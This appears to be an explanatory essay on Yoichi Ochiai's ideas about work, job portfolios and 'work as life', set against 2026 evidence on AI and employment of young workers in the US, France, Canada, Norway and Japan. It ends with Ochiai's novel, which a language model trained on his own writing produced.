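At the same event, Fujitsu's Iwao Nakayama asked Ochiai about "work-style reform", the government's campaign to change working habits, which many companies understood simply as shorter hours. Fujitsu Journal reports that Ochiai rejected the old saying that the young should work hardest. He said they should spend about half their time working and half playing, because new business ideas often come to people during play. He thought that individuals, like organisations, need diversity, both in their experiences and in how they spend their time. He was glad that the reform gave people free hours but complained that they did not know what to do with them.

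Another of his answers shows a limit to what play can do for a young employee. His laboratory had worked on about 40 projects with companies, and he said nearly all had gone well because he refused to work with companies that had no key person able to make decisions. He wanted that person to be in their late thirties to mid-forties. Young people might be excellent and full of energy, he said, but he had never seen a project succeed with one in that role, because Japanese companies would not act on their requests. So a 25-year-old with the best idea in the company may still need a 40-year-old to get it approved. That is a reason to start one's own business, as Ochiai did, though it also means taking on the risk.

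### Several occupations at once

Ochiai applies the same idea of diversity to income when he advises people to hold a portfolio of jobs. The portfolio also partly makes up for the weakness of the niche, since a newsletter with 100 subscribers can be worth writing for someone who has other work.

A portfolio of jobs protects a worker only if she is unlikely to lose them all together. Suppose a woman has two jobs, and machines have a 20% chance of taking over each within ten years. If the two risks are independent, her chance of losing both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if she translates manuals and writes advertisements, a single improvement in language software could end both jobs, and her chance of losing both may be close to 20%.

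Horie's point about hands suggests a better combination, such as translating in the mornings and repairing bicycles in the afternoons. The two jobs depend on different limits of the technology, since software may be able to translate years before a robot can free a rusted bolt. Neither Horie nor Ochiai recommends this combination, and it conflicts with the advice to do what one loves unless the person enjoys both jobs.

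### Work as life

Someone with two or three occupations, one of which began as a hobby, will have trouble saying when the working day ends, and Ochiai thinks they don't need to. He proposed this idea, "work as life," in his 2017 book *Survival Strategies for the Super-AI Age*, which lists 34 ways to prepare for the 2040s, when some people expect machines to overtake human intelligence. He returned to it in January 2018 in *日本再興戦略* ("Japan Revival Strategy"), which Fujitsu Journal called a big hit.

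In *私のワークライフバランス* ("My Work-Life Balance"), Shuntaro Aoki (2024), a researcher at Fukushima Medical University, takes Ochiai's phrase to mean that work blends naturally into daily life. He imagines travelling to a conference, working on the way and in spare moments, talking with people there, eating well and coming home refreshed. His family likes to travel, and he thinks the idea could help them enjoy their own interests while spending time together. But he calls this an ideal and says that people must choose their own balance. Researchers can also write papers while travelling, but care workers have to be with the people they help.

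One objection to treating work as life is that it invites overwork. If no hour is private, an employer can ask for any of them, and an employee who refuses may seem to lack passion. The danger was real in Japan, where full-time regular employees worked about as many hours in 2018 as in the 1990s, despite repeated attempts to reduce them. Many employers support the opposite approach. Yoshie Komuro, who took part in Keio University's *Roundtable Discussion* (2026) on working habits after the reform, runs a consultancy called Work-Life Balance that has advised more than 3,600 companies and local governments.

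Ochiai's nearest answer is his advice to manage stress rather than time. In *work as life*, nishio (2018), a reader of *Japan Revival Strategy*, came to a similar conclusion. Nishio used to think days off were for rest, but then noticed that being kept from work one cares about is stressful. Nishio proposed that it would be more useful to separate stressful activities from stress-free ones than to separate work from life. However, nishio also saw that people with more stressful work than they can manage need their days off to recover, and that the joy of working on a holiday may sound like madness to them.

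Stress is probably a better guide than hours for people who control their own work. It is a poor basis for protecting other employees, because a labour inspector can count hours but cannot easily measure how employees feel, and they may be afraid to say. People who love their work can also lose sleep over it without feeling stressed until they fall ill.

By 2023, nishio had come to see work versus life as a false choice and noted a complaint that limits on hours were harming Japanese research. The complaint concerned a rule, due in April 2024, that would require permission for more than 960 hours of overtime a year. The rule would still leave a good deal of room for work as life, because a researcher with a 40-hour week could work about 18 hours of overtime, or 58 hours in total, every week of the year before needing permission.

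## What had happened by 2026, and what Ochiai says now

By 2026 AI was writing programs, dealing with customers and drawing illustrations, although it still lacked the capable "hands" that Horie had been waiting for. Horie had expected trouble for manual workers, and Ochiai had expected it for established experts. In the best American and French data, prospects had worsened most for young people looking for a first office job.

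### Office work before hands

INSEE (2026), the French statistical office, saw signs of a downturn in computer programming employment over two years, while the value the industry produced kept rising, in both France and the United States. Creative work also changed early. In *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the Society of 2050"), a 2026 presentation to Japan's communications ministry, Inoue reported that Chinese workers who used to draw illustrations for games now correct ones drawn by AI. Nomura had listed graphic designers and manga artists among the hundred occupations it thought hard to replace.

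Inoue expects the crisis to reach creators first, then office workers in general, and manual workers last. He distinguishes generative AI, which affects writers, designers, teachers and consultants, from AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and affect accounting, personnel, customer support and sales. Manual workers would be affected once general-purpose robots arrive, which he tentatively dates to the 2030s.

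Price may no longer be the obstacle to using robots. According to Inoue, Tesla tested its humanoid robot Optimus inside the company in 2025 and planned to sell it to businesses and households from 2026 for 3 to 4.5 million yen. A robot that cost 4.5 million yen, lasted five years and needed 500,000 yen of maintenance a year would cost 1.4 million yen a year. If it worked 2,000 hours a year, that would be 700 yen an hour, well below the 1,081 yen an hour that non-regular workers earned in 2017. But if it worked half as fast as a person, the work a person does in an hour would cost 1,400 yen, plus the cost of any plates it broke.

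Inoue uses hairdressing to explain why some manual jobs are so hard to automate. Heads differ in shape, the scissors have to be accurate to a millimetre, and a wrong cut can't be undone. A good haircut is also hard to define, and the robot might injure the customer. All of these problems are more serious in surgery, which the *Job Guide* left to doctors, and many also apply to a carer lifting someone out of bed.

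The doctor's other tasks look less secure. Comparing a patient's history with known conditions and explaining the result in writing require no physical work. A person still has to operate, and someone has to take responsibility for the choice of treatment. Inoue argues that people must keep making the important decisions as long as AI might get out of control. That is a reason to have a doctor approve a diagnosis, though this takes less time than making one.

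### The gap among young Americans

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. It compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

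Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure comes from dividing one level by the other:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. For every 100 young people in such jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, when there might have been 110. About half of the shortfall is therefore an actual fall, and the rest is growth that happened only elsewhere.

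Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people in exposed jobs had not become more likely to leave or lose them. Employers had cut back on hiring, which differs from displacement in the usual sense because the young people affected never held the jobs.

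It also fits badly with Ochiai's expectation that newcomers armed with AI would push out established experts. So far the experts have stayed and the newcomers have had trouble getting in. (Payroll records cannot show whether a firm's remaining experts are the ones who learned to use AI, which would suit Ochiai better.)

How people use AI in an occupation seems to matter for employment, as well as how much they use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this classification to compare occupations, and found that where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had grown about 10 percentage points less. Greater use of AI as a helper was not associated with a similar loss, and for workers aged 41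 to 49 it was associated with a gain of about 2 points.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact size of the gap:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. The regression estimate for the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed, shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once the researchers allow for this. However, AI may be replacing precisely what graduates learn, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect.
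- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020. Their relative position rose 13 points and later fell 30, so about 13 points of the fall only undid the boom.
- **The sample.** From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey.

The last of these is the most serious. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population figures. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole divergence. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom are harder to blame for a gap that was still widening in 2026, but 19% may well be too high for the country as a whole.

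### France, Canada and Norway

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI* (October 2026) found a similar pattern in French administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at about 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and word-processing operators. In Canada, however, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026).

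| Young workers | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States, number employed, ages 22–25 | down 11% | up 10% |
| France, permanent hires, ages 21–29 | down 28% | down 7.5% |
| Canada, hiring rate, ages 15–29 | from 3.2% to 3.0% | from 4.0% to 3.3% |

The French figure, which looks the most dramatic, counts hires, and these can fall a long way without any posts disappearing. The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If a firm with 100 posts normally loses and replaces 20 people a year, and 23% fewer leave, it needs only about 15 replacements. Its hiring then drops by 23% while its staff stays at 100. People may be staying because they see fewer openings elsewhere. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment, according to the Banque de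 France, which published the study.

In Canada, hiring of young people fell by about 6% in the jobs where AI could most easily replace workers and by 17.5% in jobs with little exposure to AI. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, told The Canadian Press that tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth made it hard to isolate AI's effect. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people then. The Canadian age group starts at 15, so it includes many teenagers who are not competing for graduate jobs, which may hide a problem for people in their early twenties.

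Norway's experience makes it harder to blame AI alone. In 2025, 35% of its workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. But wide use does not necessarily mean that employers are handing whole tasks to AI, and the American losses were concentrated where people used it that way.

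### Japan's graduates and its older programmers

AI may be affecting young workers' job prospects in opposite ways in Japan and the United States. In June 2026 the business publication Toyo Keizai published an article by Takuya Hoshino whose headline contrasted youth unemployment from AI in the West with an advantage for new graduates in Japan. Inoue also describes an "ice age" for young American job seekers, but says that in Japan mid-career hiring of middle-aged programmers has declined instead. These two commentators' observations are much weaker evidence than millions of payroll records.

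Still, there is a plausible explanation. Large Japanese employers traditionally recruit graduates to train over a whole career, so they care less about what a graduate can do in the first year. The shrinking population also leaves them fewer graduates to choose from. But they hire a 45-year-old programmer for what he can already do, and if AI also does that well, he becomes harder to place than a graduate. He may keep his present job for years and notice the change only when he tries to leave. He would then need Ochiai's advice to build up several jobs, but would find it difficult to follow.

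### Measurements and forecasts

Forecasts of job losses are still much larger than the losses economists have measured. Inoue cites a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11% in a little over three and a half years, or about 3% a year. Halving employment in five years would take a fall of about 13% a year, roughly four times as fast. The two groups of workers are not identical, and AI has improved quickly, so the slower decline so far does not rule out the forecast.

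Inoue prefers to ask how many people each occupation will still need, rather than whether it will survive. He also sees little difference between AI that replaces people and AI that helps them. A program that makes slides helps a manager, but it would eliminate the job of someone employed only to make slides. But in the American data, employment held up better where people used AI as a helper, which is some reason to keep the distinction. Cheaper production can also create jobs if customers then buy a lot more, as Inoue accepts.

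Inoue's forecast for office work resembles Ochiai's picture of people directing computers. In recruitment, for instance, an agent would write the job advertisement, extract applicants' skills from their CVs and score them, propose interview dates, summarise the interviews and draft the contract. A person would give the instructions, check the work and make the final decision. Inoue calls this role "direction" and expects it to replace skill as what workers compete on.

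Like Hayashi, Inoue doubts that more than a handful of people could make a living as directors. Many others might do "ghost work", the human labour that keeps AI systems running, such as sorting violent images from harmless ones. This work is usually paid by the piece and resembles the short, machine-directed tasks of Ochiai's AI+BI society. Inoue expects most people to live on a basic income by 2050 and devote themselves to hobbies, family or play. His example payment is 70,000 yen a month, which would leave many people wanting some ghost work.

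### Ochiai after the Expo

Ochiai, now a professor at Tsukuba, wrote more about culture than employment when he looked back on his Expo pavilion in *After Expo 2025* (2026), an article he finished in December 2025. He says civilisation has reached a turning point. In his account, people use smartphones and language models every day without understanding how they work, much as early humans used fire, and can get specialist knowledge instantly. He had argued in 2018 that expertise was losing its value faster than before, and language models have made that claim much easier to believe.

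Ochiai is also writing again about the matagi, traditional bear hunters who belong to farming communities but go into the winter mountains with their own language and beliefs. In 2018 he told office workers to stop farming and hunt. The matagi do both, which makes them a more practical model for someone who needs to keep a salary, though Ochiai uses them to describe life in digital nature, not to give career advice.

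He also sees the lines between maker and user, author and reader, and composer and DJ fading. He compares the result to folk craft and expects it to bring art, research and daily life back together. This is an attractive description of culture but a less promising way to earn money, because people who can make things for themselves have less reason to pay somebody else.

### A novel from 350 million characters

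Ochiai tested some of these ideas on his own work. His first commercially published novel, *すべては計算でできている* ("Everything Is Made of Computation"), came out on 18 September 2026. It follows a 29-year-old systems engineer who talks with an AI about unfairness at work, jealousy, marriage, his parents and death. In an interview, Real Sound's *1文字も書いていない* ("I Haven't Written a Single Character", 2026), Ochiai said that a language model wrote the entire novel.

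He began with an existing model and built a harness, the tools and rules within which a model works, and a loop that determined how the model went over its own drafts. The results disappointed him because the narration was flat and nothing in it felt new, so in February he also began training the model on his own writing. The early versions were no good, but around July the prose suddenly improved, and he rebuilt the harness to suit the new model.

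The training data came to 350 million characters, which Ochiai compares to about 4,000 paperbacks. Posts on X made up about 20 million, articles on the publishing platform note 25 million, and transcripts of interviews and conversations 30 million. The remaining data, nearly four-fifths of the total, included old diaries from a social network, emails, chat messages and the contents of the Mac he used as a student.

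Ochiai told Real Sound that the private and spoken material made the difference. He said a model trained only on someone's published books produces something like a parody, and that his roughly 250 research papers did not help because papers follow a set form. He refused to correct the text or tell the AI to fix particular passages. The AI revised the text after the first draft, wrote the afterword and made the cover.

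Ochiai estimates that he wrote about 300 million characters of the collection himself. Over twenty years, that would be some 41,000 a day, or about a hundred pages of Japanese manuscript paper. Hardly anyone could keep that up, so the figure may include repeated text or text that software helped to write. Ochiai, who had a book to sell, decided for himself that the model had his style right. The interview doesn't describe a blind test in which readers tried to tell the model's prose from his.

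Even so, the experiment is good evidence that know-how isn't safe just because its owner cannot explain it. The harness's explicit rules and procedures did not produce the prose Ochiai wanted on their own, but adding examples brought the model much closer. He had predicted this in *Digital Nature*. His style was hard to copy mainly because the most useful examples were on his own computers and in his private messages.

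Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers had grown faster in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge, which seems to support the opposite view. The two results are compatible if tacit knowledge protects people mainly while nobody has recorded it. A writer's habits are recorded in the text they produce, but an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse leaves few written traces.

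Most workers leave far less text behind than Ochiai. An accounts clerk who writes 5,000 characters a day for 240 days a year would need almost 300 years to reach 350 million. But her employer needs a model that can get late payers to pay, not one that copies her prose style, and a model might learn to do that within a year or two from the emails and recorded calls of 300 clerks. Unlike Ochiai, who owned the records his model learned from, the clerk probably does not own hers.

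The novel also complicates Inoue's claim that AI lets an idea become a product at almost no cost. Ochiai spent months collecting data and training models, which he says was most of the work. He still had to do the engineering and use his own taste to decide which version read well. Inoue would call that decision a value judgement. He thinks AI can imitate such judgements from data but cannot make truly new ones, because it has no body and no experience of its own. Ochiai made a similar point to Real Sound, saying that individuality does not come through unless a life has some flavour. He could now have the same model write a second novel with much less effort, but he would still have to decide whether it was worth publishing.
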